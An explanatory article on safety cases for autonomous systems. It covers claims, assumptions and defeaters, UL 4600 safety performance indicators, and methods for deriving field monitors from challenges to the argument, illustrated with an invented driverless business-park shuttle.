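# Deriving field indicators from the claims, assumptions and defeaters of a safety case

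## Safety cases and the ways they can fail after release

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies write safety cases for railways, aircraft, nuclear reactors, medical devices and, more recently, driverless vehicles. In some industries, a regulator must accept the case before the system may operate. The wider term "assurance case" covers arguments of the same form about any important property, such as security.

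In certification by prescribed steps, the manufacturer follows a set process, and the regulator presumes that the process yields a safe product. With a safety case, the manufacturer has to explain why the evidence is enough, so a reviewer can disagree with a particular step of the explanation. But the manufacturer normally writes the safety case before the system has carried passengers. The case relies on tests, estimates and guesses about how people will behave, and some of these will turn out wrong in use.

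### The parts of the argument

An invented example is a driverless shuttle that carries staff around a business park at up to 5 metres per second. The top claim in one part of its safety case is that the shuttle is acceptably unlikely to hit a pedestrian. Nobody can test that claim directly, so the developer supports it with two narrower ones. The first is that the shuttle detects at least 999 of every 1,000 people who come within 12 metres of it. The second is that, after detecting someone, it stops within two seconds and 6 metres. The evidence for detection is 10,000 staged crossings on a test track, in which the shuttle failed to detect four people. The evidence for stopping is a report of brake tests on wet and dry roads with a full load.

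The argument applies only in its context, which is daylight driving on the park's own roads at the stated speed. It also assumes that people near the road walk, at no more than 2 metres per second. The developer needs this assumption to work out how far a person could move while the shuttle brakes. In that time a walker covers at most 4 metres and the shuttle at most 6, so if they start 12 metres apart they cannot meet before the shuttle has stopped.

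As an outline:

- Top claim: the shuttle is acceptably unlikely to hit a pedestrian.
  - Context: the park's own roads, in daylight, at up to 5 metres per second.
  - Assumption: people near the road move at no more than 2 metres per second.
  - Detection claim: the shuttle detects people within 12 metres, missing no more than one in 1,000.
    - Evidence: 10,000 staged crossings, four misses.
  - Stopping claim: the shuttle stops within two seconds and 6 metres of detecting a person.
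    - Evidence: brake test report, wet and dry, full load.

Engineers often draw such outlines as diagrams in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The reference definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body whose working group maintains the notation. In a GSN diagram, a claim is called a goal, and a reference to an item of evidence is called a solution. A strategy explains how the lower claims together support the higher one. Context and assumption keep their ordinary names. SCSC defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement, and an assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument beneath it.

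A rival notation called Claims, Argument, Evidence has much the same structure. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who used it to write template arguments for autonomous systems, describe an assumption as a claim asserted without justification. This description is useful because it means an assumption can be false in the same way a claim can.

Context and assumptions are easy to confuse in a written safety case, but the difference matters after release. If the park's owner starts operating the shuttle at night, it is outside the conditions the case covers, and nobody has argued that it is safe there. If people start running towards the road, the shuttle is still within its stated conditions, but an assumption in the argument no longer holds.

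None of this makes the top claim true, since SCSC states that the notation only documents an argument that someone asserts. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, warned that when the diagram starts with the claim that the aircraft is acceptably safe, the work underneath can become self-fulfilling.

### Three kinds of defeater

A traditional safety case is a positive argument in which reasoning steps grounded on evidence and assumptions support a top claim (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, 2024). A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from one to the other. Argumentation theory sorts defeaters by their target, and Prakken, in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, derives the three kinds from the three parts of an argument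 that can be attacked.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. Suppose a review of the shuttle's recorded video shows that it fails to detect three of every 1,000 people. The detection claim allows at most one, so it is false.

An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Suppose the logging software on the test track dropped every crossing during which the camera restarted. Then four misses in 10,000 is an undercount, and the real figure is unknown. The detection claim may still be true, but the test no longer supports it.

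An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion does not follow, even though everything beneath it is true. Suppose some staff ride electric scooters at 6 metres per second. In the two seconds the shuttle needs to stop, a scooter covers 12 metres, which is the whole detection distance. Even if the shuttle detects the rider on time and brakes exactly as the tests showed, the two can collide before the shuttle stops.

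*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) gives a software example in which undermining and undercutting defeaters are harder to tell apart. The claim is that a system is acceptably reliable, meaning its probability of failure on demand is below 0.001. The evidence is that static analysis, in which a tool inspects code without running it, found no coding errors. If the engineers did not analyse all of the code, that undermines the evidence. Static analysis also does not find timing errors or mistakes in the requirements. This undercuts the inference from the evidence to the claim, because the system may still fail too often even if the engineers analysed all of the code and the result is correct.

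Writers in this tradition word a doubt according to the type of defeater. Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* that "unless" introduces a rebutting or an undercutting defeater and "but" introduces an undermining one. For example, a rebutting defeater might read "The shuttle detects people reliably, unless it misses three in 1,000", and an undermining one "The test log shows four misses, but the software dropped some crossings".

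The labels for defeaters are not used consistently. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues use only two, rebutting and undercutting. SCSC uses these terms differently in its advice on reviewing arguments and its advice on recording challenges, and acknowledges this in a footnote. In the review advice, undercutting has the meaning given above. For example, a driver doing 80 miles per hour appears to be breaking the speed limit, until someone adds that the road is private. Anyone reading another organisation's safety case does better to check what each defeater attacks than to rely on its label.

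SCSC warns that it is easy to challenge valid evidence when the fault lies in how someone has used it. If an engineer files the scooter problem as a doubt about the brake report, a colleague will repeat the brake tests, get the same good results and close the issue.

A defeater is also only a candidate until someone settles it. The developer might recount the misses from the raw test video, find four after all, and so defeat the doubt about the logging software. Safety arguments are inductive, meaning their premises make the conclusion probable but don't guarantee it, so a critic can always imagine some fact that would break a step. It isn't sensible to pursue every such doubt, and SCSC asks reviewers to judge which of them deserve an answer.

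### How a sound case goes bad

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, consider it almost inevitable that a safety case will need updating after release, however good it was at the time and even if neither the system nor the regulations change. The case rests on predicted behaviour, which the operator can now compare with the system's actual behaviour.

A safety case can fail after release because the system's environment changes. The shuttle's developer may have been right about walking pace when the case was written, but that assumption can become false if a scooter rental firm opens by the gate. The environment also includes the people who work with the system, and their habits change over time. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British train cabs. The safety argument assumes, perhaps without stating it, that drivers notice the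 buzzer and act. If it sounds more often than necessary, a driver can learn to cancel it by reflex and carry on as if it had not sounded. The argument then fails even though the equipment still works and the test results are still valid.

The system itself can change after release. When developers replace cameras, fix bugs or retrain models, the existing evidence describes an earlier version of the system. *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk* notes that evidence can stop supporting a claim because it reflects old development artefacts. The shuttle's new software may well detect people better than the old version, but the 10,000 staged crossings are no longer evidence of how well the shuttle detects them. An update is therefore an undercutting defeater even when it improves the system.

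A safety case can fail even when nothing has changed since release, because an estimate was wrong from the start. Safety engineers often have to predict how often a component will fail, and Kelly and McDermid point out that operating data may contradict the rate the argument depends on. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems through the Analysis of Safety Arguments* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) distinguishes initially wrong predictions from those that became wrong after deployment. The two can look the same in the field. If the shuttle misses three people in 1,000, the operator cannot tell from that count alone whether the cause is an optimistic test, a bad update or an increase in scooter riders.

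The hardest failures to watch for are the ones nobody considered. If the shuttle brakes hard for a pedestrian, as it should, and a standing passenger falls and breaks a wrist, every claim in the outline still holds, because the developer argued only about the safety of people outside the vehicle. Safety cases commonly rest on a list of hazards, and one of SCSC's sample assumptions is that all credible hazards have been identified. No single measurement can confirm that. An operator learns that it was false from an incident report, a complaint, or an odd pattern in data collected for another purpose, so the case needs a channel for reporting surprises as well as checks on its existing claims.

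Requirements can also change. Kelly and McDermid mention that regulators added a rule on thrust reversers after one deployed in flight on a Lauda Air jet. Thrust reversers redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft after landing. They also mention that the owners of Britain's Magnox nuclear reactors wanted to run the plants beyond the lifetime assumed in the original safety cases. Sensors on the aircraft or reactors would not have detected either change, so someone has to be responsible for checking the safety case against the regulations and the business plan.

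Keeping a safety case up to date is harder when its assumptions are unwritten. Kelly and McDermid, drawing partly on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, found that many cases left assumptions implicit, so engineers had to reconstruct them to judge the effect of a change. For artificial intelligence, the basic routine for updating safety cases is still unsettled. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which proposes that developers of the most capable models write safety cases, lists when and how to update them after deployment as a question for further research.

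### Leading and lagging indicators

Operators need measurements to catch these failures. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for the chemical industry, makes a useful distinction between two kinds. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wrote it with the Chemical Industries Association.

A leading indicator is meant to warn before a loss happens. In the guide, it is a routine check that people are carrying out the activities that control a risk. An example for the shuttle would be the share of scheduled camera calibrations that the maintenance team completes on time. A lagging indicator counts losses, incidents or failures that have already happened. An example would be how many times a month the shuttle was still moving when a pedestrian came within a metre of it.

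An event can count as lagging even if nobody is hurt, because HSE includes near misses if they show that a control failed to deliver its intended safety outcome. The monthly count of close passes therefore measures past failures of detection and braking, and also gives early warning of a possible collision.

HSE complains that too many companies rely on failure data alone. They learn that a control has decayed only when something goes wrong, and whether the result is minor or catastrophic is often a matter of chance. The guide describes senior managers who sincerely believed their controls were working until a major incident showed otherwise. Failure data are also a weak guide to the risk of rare accidents, because a safe shuttle can be expected to go a year without a collision, but a mediocre one can do the same by luck.

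Leading indicators have the opposite weakness. The maintenance team can complete every calibration on schedule while the number of scooters outside the gate grows. Checking an activity is useful only to the extent that the activity is linked to the outcome, and that link also needs testing.

Neither sort of measurement bears on a safety case until someone ties it to a particular part of the argument. This means going through the case and deciding, for each thing that could go wrong, what to measure, what value matters and which claim it bears on. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses the term safety performance indicator for a metric that has both a threshold and a claim attached. For the scooters, the metric is how fast people approach the road, which the shuttle's cameras could record. The threshold is 3 metres per second, because at that speed a person covers 6 metres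 while the shuttle covers the other 6 metres of the 12-metre gap. A reading above the threshold counts against the assumption about walking pace, and therefore against the top claim, even while the detection and stopping claims remain true.

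## What UL 4600 requires of a safety performance indicator

UL 4600 is a safety standard for products that move without human supervision, such as self-driving cars, mining vehicles and small drones. Underwriters Laboratories, an American non-profit that writes safety standards, first published it in April 2020. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), extended it to driverless trucks. The American National Standards Institute's web store still listed that edition as the most recent in June 2026.

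UL 4600 governs the argument for safety, whereas many product standards prescribe a technology or a set of tests. "We're standardizing the safety case," Carnegie Mellon University engineer Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The standard lists topics that a safety case must address, and the developer makes claims about them and supports the claims with evidence. UL states that the standard sets no acceptable risk levels or pass/fail criteria for safety. The developer of the business-park shuttle would therefore have to propose the limit of one undetected pedestrian in 1,000, explain why that is good enough, and show that the shuttle meets it.

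Chapters 5 to 17 are the core of the standard. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes them as numbered clauses with more detailed points, called prompt elements, under them. Each prompt element has one of five ranks: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended, or pitfall, which means a known way of going wrong. According to Koopman's unofficial answers in Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a developer may leave out topics that don't apply to its vehicle. An independent assessor must audit the safety case, mainly for completeness and traceability, but can work for the developer's own company.

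### Metric, evidence, threshold and claim

The first edition of UL 4600 described safety performance indicators as performance metrics specifically related to safety. Koopman found this so general that people tended to use the label for metrics that had nothing to do with safety. In June 2021 he published a stricter definition on his blog, Safe Autonomy, in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*. It defines an indicator as a metric "supported by evidence" that is compared with a threshold to "condition a claim" in the safety case. Ratiu and colleagues quote his wording as the standard's own definition.

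The metric can be a rate of events on the road, such as incidents per million kilometres. It can also be a measure of maintenance or software quality, such as mistakes per thousand repairs or significant defects per thousand lines of code.

"Supported by evidence" means that the values come from measurement. The stopping distances the shuttle logs each time it brakes could be an indicator. If its engineers calculate from its weight and brake force that it stops within 6 metres, the calculation may help to support the stopping claim, but it isn't an indicator.

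The threshold is necessary because a number alone doesn't show whether performance is good enough. Koopman's example on Safe Autonomy is a camera that fails to detect 1% of objects, which may or may not be acceptable depending on the rest of the vehicle. Suppose the shuttle has two cameras that each miss one person in 100, and it stops if either detects someone. If the cameras fail independently, both miss the same person about once in 10,000 times, ten times better than the detection claim requires. If half of the people one camera misses are also missed by the other, perhaps because both perform poorly in low sun, the shuttle misses five people in 1,000, and the claim is false. Each camera's miss rate is 1% in both cases, so a threshold for one camera has to take account of what the other sensors contribute.

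A threshold can be a single number or the boundary of a region of safe combinations of speed, distance and road surface. Either way, the comparison normally has to be true or false, and there is a violation when it is false.

The last part of the definition is the claim, which the indicator "conditions." This means that a satisfied indicator supports the claim and a violated one counts against it. A metric without a claim is not a safety performance indicator, even if the company monitors it closely.

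### Metrics that fail the definition

Metrics that don't qualify as safety performance indicators are key performance indicators (KPIs), which track quality or progress. Examples are fuel economy and smoothness in corners, which matters to passengers' comfort but may have little to do with how often the vehicle crashes. Koopman grants that smoothness and crash rate might be correlated, since sloppy steering could cause both jerky corners and crashes, but this is only a possibility until someone shows it.

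A metric can change category when the safety case changes. *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) lists a low-speed shuttle in Ohio that made an emergency stop for a false alarm in 2020 and injured a passenger. The safety case for the business-park shuttle has no claim about its passengers, so braking force is only a KPI with respect to their safety. If the developer adds a claim that standing passengers are unlikely to fall, and sets a braking-force threshold for it, braking force becomes a safety performance indicator.

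The distinction between SPIs and KPIs therefore depends on how complete the safety case is. Under Koopman's definition, anything related to safety belongs in the case, so anything outside it is unrelated to safety. That rule is sensible for a finished case but can mislead when the case has gaps, since a metric may lack a claim only because the developer forgot to make one. An engineer who finds a metric without a claim should check whether the case is missing one before classifying the metric as a KPI.

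### What a violation does to a claim

In Koopman's reading, if the indicator is false, the linked claim has been falsified and the developer should update the argument. Carlson, in slides for safety practitioners, says only that the linked claim becomes "potentially invalid".

The softer reading is easier to defend when the metric is a rate estimated from a sample. Suppose the shuttle misses exactly one person in 1,000 over the long run, which the detection claim allows. A review of 1,000 encounters would still find three or more misses about 8% of the time. A count of three is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the claim false. The strict reading suits claims that a single observation can refute, such as a claim that the shuttle never moves with a door open.

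A satisfied indicator is even weaker evidence. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its indicator remains true, because the indicator doesn't catch every way the claim can fail. If the shuttle's miss count comes only from daytime video, it can stay at zero while the shuttle misses people at dusk.

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) give each claim degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour and *s* against, belief is *r*/(*r*+*s*+2), disbelief is *s*/(*r*+*s*+2) and uncertainty is 2/(*r*+*s*+2). In their example, software that detects traffic cones found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, so belief in the performance claim starts at about 0.956 and disbelief at 0.043, before they add some uncertainty for the quality of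 the test data. In a driving simulator, each frame in which the software misses too large a share of the nearby cones counts as a violation.

Adding the new counts to the old ones would work badly as an alarm, because belief can rise despite violations. If 98 frames pass and two are violations, it rises from 0.956 to 0.957. Herd and colleagues therefore add a rule that moves belief straight to disbelief when violations occur, while periods without violations gradually raise confidence. They acknowledge that this departs from standard Bayesian updating to get a faster response. The result is useful for warning people, but it shouldn't be read as the probability that the claim is true.

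Some violations are visible only across a fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident, even early on, may be the one allowed, so the operator has to check the whole fleet's history to see whether there have been too many. This is one difference between an indicator and a safety monitor inside a vehicle, which can order the vehicle to stop. Some violations may trigger such a shutdown, but for many, a single vehicle could do nothing useful.

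### The clauses on indicators

Chapter 16 deals with metrics and indicators. Ratiu and colleagues summarise its clauses as follows:

- 16.1.1: the safety case must incorporate safety performance indicators.
- 16.2.1 to 16.2.5: how the developer defines them.
- 16.3.1: collecting violations and metric data.
- 16.3.2: improving the product in response to the data.
- 16.3.3: using other data to validate the indicators and improve their power to predict.

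A note in UL 4600 (16.2.2.6.2) rules out relying on lagging indicators alone, so the developer also needs leading ones. Whether a set of indicators meets this requirement can depend on how near misses are classified. Koopman treats them as partly leading, because a vehicle with many near misses will probably crash eventually, whereas HSE counts them as lagging when they show a failed control. A fleet operator who tracks only collisions and near misses could therefore argue that it complies under Koopman's definition, but it would have no leading indicators under HSE's. Adding an earlier measure, such as how often the cameras classify an object with low confidence, would give it a leading indicator under both.

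Other chapters also affect indicators. Prompt 6.5.1.3 highly recommends that developers use leading metrics to estimate the risk that remains after mitigation, then compare those estimates with lagging results and re-calibrate. For the shuttle, the developer might use the rate of hard braking to predict two close passes a month. If the shuttle has six, the developer has to revise the risk it infers from hard braking, even if the rate of hard braking hasn't risen.

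Clause 14.6.2 covers risks from software updates, and one of its prompts requires the developer to consider whether the indicators need updating too. An update can make an indicator misleading without making the vehicle less safe. Suppose an indicator counts detections in which the shuttle's software reports less than 60% confidence. If a retrained model reports lower confidence for the same detections, the count will jump even though the shuttle detects objects as well as before. The opposite error is worse, because a model that reports higher confidence could hide a real decline in detection.

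A note in chapter 9 calls for the developer to tie indicator data to the configuration that produced them. Without that link, a violation by one configuration can go unnoticed. For example, half of a shuttle fleet might run the old software and miss 0.4 people per 1,000, while the other half runs a new version and misses 1.4. If both halves meet the same number of people, the average is 0.9, which is within the threshold of one even though the new version violates the detection claim.

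One prompt in Chapter 5 requires indicators for aspects of the product that are difficult to reproduce, where it is hard to check the original case's evidence by repeating a test. Another highly recommends metrics for evaluating the company's safety culture.

### Koopman's kinds of indicator

A presentation by Edge Case Research (2020), the company that worked with UL to develop the standard, lists three questions for indicators: whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether the field data look as expected. In a fuller account, Safe Autonomy's *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020), Koopman sorts the standard's metrics into four kinds.

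System-level indicators concern outcomes for the whole vehicle. They include collisions, injuries and deaths, as well as near misses and breaches of traffic rules.

Indicators of ineffective mitigation check whether faults and hazards occur more often than the safety case assumes. Koopman's example is a vehicle whose computers exchange data over a network. The design assumes that the receiving computers will discard one packet in a million as corrupt. In the field, they discard one in ten. The computers may tolerate these losses, so the vehicle may still drive normally. But corruption is 100,000 times as frequent as the designers assumed, so the error checks are probably missing some corrupt packets.

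Backup equipment can hide a problem in the same way. Koopman describes a car with two computers, either of which can take over from the other. The safety calculation assumes that a computer fails once a year, but one of them is failing every ten minutes. Although a passenger could ride all day without noticing, the two computers will fail together far sooner than the calculation predicts.

The same reasoning applies to cameras and other sensors. A vehicle that combines three sensors by majority vote can identify some of the objects that one sensor misses by recording each time that sensor disagrees with the other two. A sensor that is outvoted too often, or always on the same type of object, is weaker than the safety case assumes. However, this method records nothing when all three sensors miss a person.

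Indicators of surprise track events that the designers didn't anticipate. They can measure how often the software classifies an object with poor confidence, or how often an object that matters for safety flickers between classifications. Software engineers have long estimated the bugs left in a program from how quickly testers are still finding new ones, and Koopman adapts this to driverless cars by tracking how often surprises occur. If testers meet a surprise every hour, the public will probably meet them about as often after release. He warns against just counting the times a safety driver takes over, because many takeovers have other causes, such as an ordinary software bug. Someone has to review each incident and decide whether it shows a gap in the requirements. These indicators come closest to revealing a hazard missing from the original list, but only if people investigate odd behaviour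 that did no harm.

Recovery indicators track fallback systems, such as a routine that pulls the vehicle over when a sensor fails. The operator needs to know how often the vehicle uses the fallback and how often the fallback works. If the safety case assumes that the fallback works 99% of the time but it works only 90% of the time, it fails ten times as often as assumed. If the faults that trigger it are also twice as common as expected, there are 20 times as many failed recoveries as assumed.

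### The narrower term in aviation

Aviation also uses the term safety performance indicator, but for metrics from the operational phase and from an organisation's safety management system. Koopman describes the UL 4600 meaning as a superset, because it adds technical metrics and metrics from the design stage. Examples in his 2021 slides include the rate of defects in the design process and how often a vehicle enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian. Someone used to the aviation meaning may therefore overlook indicators that begin before the first vehicle is on the road.

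In aviation, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) also proposes linking measurements to a safety case, mainly through a model of the risks and the barriers against them. Field measurements would then lead to a revised assessment of operational risk. The paper's example is an aircraft that taxis autonomously.

### What the standard leaves to the engineer

UL describes its requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient", and expects design teams to add to the lists of prompts. Developers therefore make many of the judgements about indicators, starting with what "safe" means. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the standard defines "safe" as having acceptable risk, as defined by the safety case. They describe reports of robotaxis in San Francisco getting in the way of emergency crews, including 74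 incidents from the fire department. None of the incidents definitively led to an injury, but they delayed and distracted the crews. If a company's safety case covers only crashes, a blocked fire engine violates no indicator, because the case makes no claim about it.

The developer also chooses which claims get indicators. Ratiu and colleagues consider it infeasible to attach one to every claim in a large safety case. The developer therefore needs a reason for each omission, and a lack of data is a weak reason if much of the argument depends on the claim.

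UL 4600 also leaves thresholds to the developer. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which used the pre-publication voting draft of the standard, reports that a claim of acceptable perception must be supported by at least the rates of false negatives (objects the vehicle misses) and false positives (objects it detects that aren't there). The standard leaves it to the manufacturer to show that these rates are good enough. Calculating acceptable rates from safety margins and a risk budget is a separate problem.

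Finally, the developer has to justify the set as a whole. Ratiu and colleagues observe that the reasons a particular set is sufficient often stay implicit, and they propose an argument pattern to make them explicit. An assessor can confirm that each indicator meets the definition by checking that it has a metric, a threshold and a claim, but still has to ask what could make the safety case false while every indicator stays within its threshold.

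## Finding what to monitor by asking what would defeat each claim

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy propose deriving indicators from the safety case. For each part of the argument, engineers ask what could happen in operation that would defeat it, and then arrange to find out if it does. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy object that current approaches often monitor whatever information happens to be available, or rely only on engineers' judgement. Starting from data the system already records is easiest, but a shuttle that logs its speed, braking and battery charge then gets indicators for those quantities whether or not the safety case depends on them.

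### From a challenge to a threshold

The developer works through four steps before release:

1. Take one element of the argument, such as a claim, an assumption or a test result.
2. Write down the challenge that operation could raise against it, as a statement that could become true after release.
3. Name the counter-evidence, which is the observation that would show that the challenge has come true.
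4. Specify a monitor (what to watch), a criterion (how to judge what the monitor shows) and a threshold (the point at which the result counts against the element). Hawkins and Ryan Conmy call the threshold a trigger.

Reviewers usually record a challenge to a safety argument because they already doubt it. Here the challenges are conditions that could become true later. For example, "The software has changed since release" is false on the day of release, but if it becomes true, part of the argument may fail. If it does, an operator who isn't watching for the change will go on relying on a safety case that no longer holds.

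Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use the example of the component that detects objects in a self-driving car. The main claim is that this component meets its safety requirement. The developer supports it with test results and an argument that engineers designed and built the component properly. The test results support the claim only if the test cases were sufficient for the conditions the car will meet and the test platform was similar enough to the real car.

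Each of these statements can fail in a different way. Poor performance on the road would contradict the main claim. Unexpected driving conditions would cast doubt on the choice of test cases, and a new sensor or processor would cast doubt on the test platform. After a software update, the argument about careful development would no longer describe the program in use.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy turn such challenges into a nine-row table. Four of the rows appear below. They don't give the challenge behind the calibration row, so its wording here is an inference.

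| Challenge | Monitor | Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car performs worse on the road than the requirement allows | Pedestrians missed across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | 10% above the rate in the test results |
| The car meets conditions that the developer did not predict | Camera images from normal operation | Light levels, surfaces, colours and similar properties | Images outside the distribution of the test images |
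| The camera is less accurate than it was in testing | Camera calibration | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |
| The detection software has changed since release | Software version | Any change to the detection software | An unapproved version is running |

The row for missed pedestrians is the most direct, because it measures what the claim is about. If the car missed two pedestrians per 1,000 miles in testing, the threshold would be 2.2, which is still within the safety requirement because the test results were comfortably better than required. But a car can't count the people it failed to see, and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy don't explain how the operator would learn of a miss. Without a second source, such as staff who review recorded video, the count includes only the misses that somebody happened to notice.

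The row for camera images can give an earlier warning. If the developer tested the car only on dry roads, the first snowfall changes the colours and surfaces in the images immediately, while the fleet might need weeks to accumulate enough misses to cross the other threshold. The snow is an undercutting defeater because the test results are still accurate but no longer support the claim. The row's threshold is unfinished, because every camera occasionally produces an odd image. An engineer who adopts the row has to decide how many images must be unusual, and by how much, to count as a violation.

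The calibration row checks a maintenance activity, so it is a leading indicator. It can't show whether the camera is accurate. If something knocks the camera out of line the day after a calibration, the indicator stays satisfied for six months. Another of the nine rows covers this case by measuring how quickly the camera's images drift, with the threshold set at the rate the designers assumed.

The row for the software version is simple to check, but its challenge comes true whenever the software changes, while its indicator shows a violation only when nobody has approved the new version. If a manager approves an update without repeating the tests, the indicator stays satisfied even though the test evidence describes the old software. The row is therefore reliable only if the approval process ensures that the tests are repeated.

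### Sensors and paperwork

Some of the nine monitors are instruments on the car that examine the camera's images, measure its drift and check whether the lidar, a laser sensor, is still sending data. Others are records that people keep, such as reports of bugs, incidents and changes to the vehicle. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count all nine as run-time monitors.

Monitors based on paperwork are cheap and can reveal changes that no sensor on the car would detect, but they depend on somebody filing the record and sending it to the right place. Suppose an independent garage replaces a broken camera with a different model. The new camera works, so the car reports no fault, but the test platform no longer matches the car. The operator will only find out if the garage reports the change. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy note that the information for their example would come from fleet owners, garages, manufacturers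 and private owners, and that some organisation must take responsibility for collecting it.

For the business-park shuttle, the site owner's calendar is the obvious record to collect. It would show in advance that a running club plans to meet by the road on Thursdays, which would defeat the assumption that people near the road walk. The cameras would detect the runners only once they were there.

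### Confidence from eliminated doubts

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method generates challenges, but developers also need to track which ones they have already answered with evidence. Eliminative argumentation provides a way to do this. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein based it on an idea that goes back to the philosopher Francis Bacon, that people are justified in believing a claim only to the extent that they have eliminated reasons to doubt it. On this view, a successful test adds confidence only when the developer can identify the doubt it removes.

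Their example is the keypad of a medical device. One claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous, and two pieces of evidence support it. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and the logs from user trials show no errors. Goodenough and colleagues then list six reasons why this evidence might not be enough:

- The experts may have reviewed an old version of the design.
- The review process may have been deficient.
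- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials to expose every ambiguity.
- The people in the trials may not have been typical users.
- The conditions in the trials may not have been typical.

In the example, the developer has eliminated the first four doubts. Goodenough and colleagues write the resulting confidence as 4|6, which they read as "four out of six" and not as a fraction. They call the remaining two doubts, about typical users and typical conditions, residual doubt.

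The count is easy to misuse. If the developer thought of ten more trivial doubts and eliminated them all, the score would rise to 14|16, but the two serious doubts would remain unresolved. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) reports a related objection from the assurance researcher Patrick Graydon that such scores can rank arguments but can't show how far apart they are. Goodenough and colleagues consider the total uninteresting and care mainly about the doubts that remain.

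Goodenough and colleagues stop looking for doubts about a supporting claim when it is so obvious that no further doubt is credible. A reviewer may disagree with this judgement, but the diagram at least shows where the developer stopped.

BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical equipment, first used the technique for a certification in 2018. The company says the technique seems to make the safety case more honest, but concedes that this may not suit someone trying to certify an inadequate product. Diemert, who prepares safety cases professionally, recalls at least one high-risk infrastructure project that went into service late because of doubts this kind of analysis exposed.

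### Doubts that only use can settle

The two remaining doubts about the keypad are good candidates for monitoring. No laboratory trial can fully settle whether its participants were typical, because the developer doesn't yet know who will use the device. After release, the hospital can record who uses it and where. If the trials involved only experienced nurses on day shifts, the developer could track the share of entries that trainees and night staff make, and how often each group corrects a mistake. A much higher correction rate at night would be evidence against the claim about the markings.

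Some doubts are open only because nobody has done the work to resolve them, and these should not become indicators. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, suggest that a safety case should include evidence the developer expects to obtain later, marked as unavailable until it arrives. They illustrate this with a simplified part of a case for an air traffic control system. The controllers' software identifies each aircraft by a code, and if two aircraft use the same code, it may show the altitude of one as that of the other. The developer claims, based partly on simulations, that the system detects duplicate codes in time.

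There are two open doubts about the simulations. First, they may not have covered enough operating conditions. Diemert and colleagues allow only low confidence on this point because the coverage analysis that would answer it is unavailable. Engineers can do that analysis at their desks, so it should be a task on the project plan, not an indicator. Second, the simulation models may not represent the real system. This doubt is a better target for monitoring, since the operator can compare the duplicates that occur in service with those in the simulations.

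Monitoring should cover doubts settled before release as well as those still open, because a settled doubt can return. On release day, the developer of the self-driving car knows which software is installed and when the technicians calibrated the camera. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's table still includes both, because a software update or the passage of time can bring the doubt back. When the developer eliminates a doubt, it should therefore also ask what would reopen it.

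All these types of doubt apply to the business-park shuttle. Recounting the misses from the raw test video would permanently settle the doubt about the logging software, so that doubt needs no indicator. The developer can confirm before release that the shuttle runs the tested software, but the next update could change that, so the operator has to keep checking the version.

Only use can show whether the people in the staged crossings resembled the staff at the park. The developer can stage crossings with umbrellas and trolleys, but it can't stage everything that people will wear or carry. If the operator reviews video of people who looked unlike anyone in the tests and finds that the shuttle detected the first 3,000 without a miss, it could reasonably resolve the doubt, because a shuttle that missed one in 1,000 such people would have only about a 5% chance of detecting all 3,000. If the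 shuttle meets 20 such people a day, this takes 150 days. Until then, the doubt should stay open in the safety case, with an indicator attached.

This approach attaches the indicator to the defeater instead of the claim, which Diemert also allows. The indicator shows whether a doubt someone imagined is credible, and a reader can trace that doubt up through the argument to see which claims it threatens.

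### A question for each part of the argument

Goodenough and colleagues look for defeaters that rebut each claim, undermine each piece of evidence or undercut each inference. To find things to monitor, it helps to turn this search into questions about the system in service, and to add a question about assumptions.

| Part of the argument | Question to ask | An answer for the shuttle | What to monitor |
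|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | If this were false, who or what would notice? | Staff start to use scooters, and the cameras see people moving faster than a walk | Speed at which people approach the road |
| Claim | What would happen in service if this were false? | The shuttle passes people without detecting them | Misses found in reviewed video |
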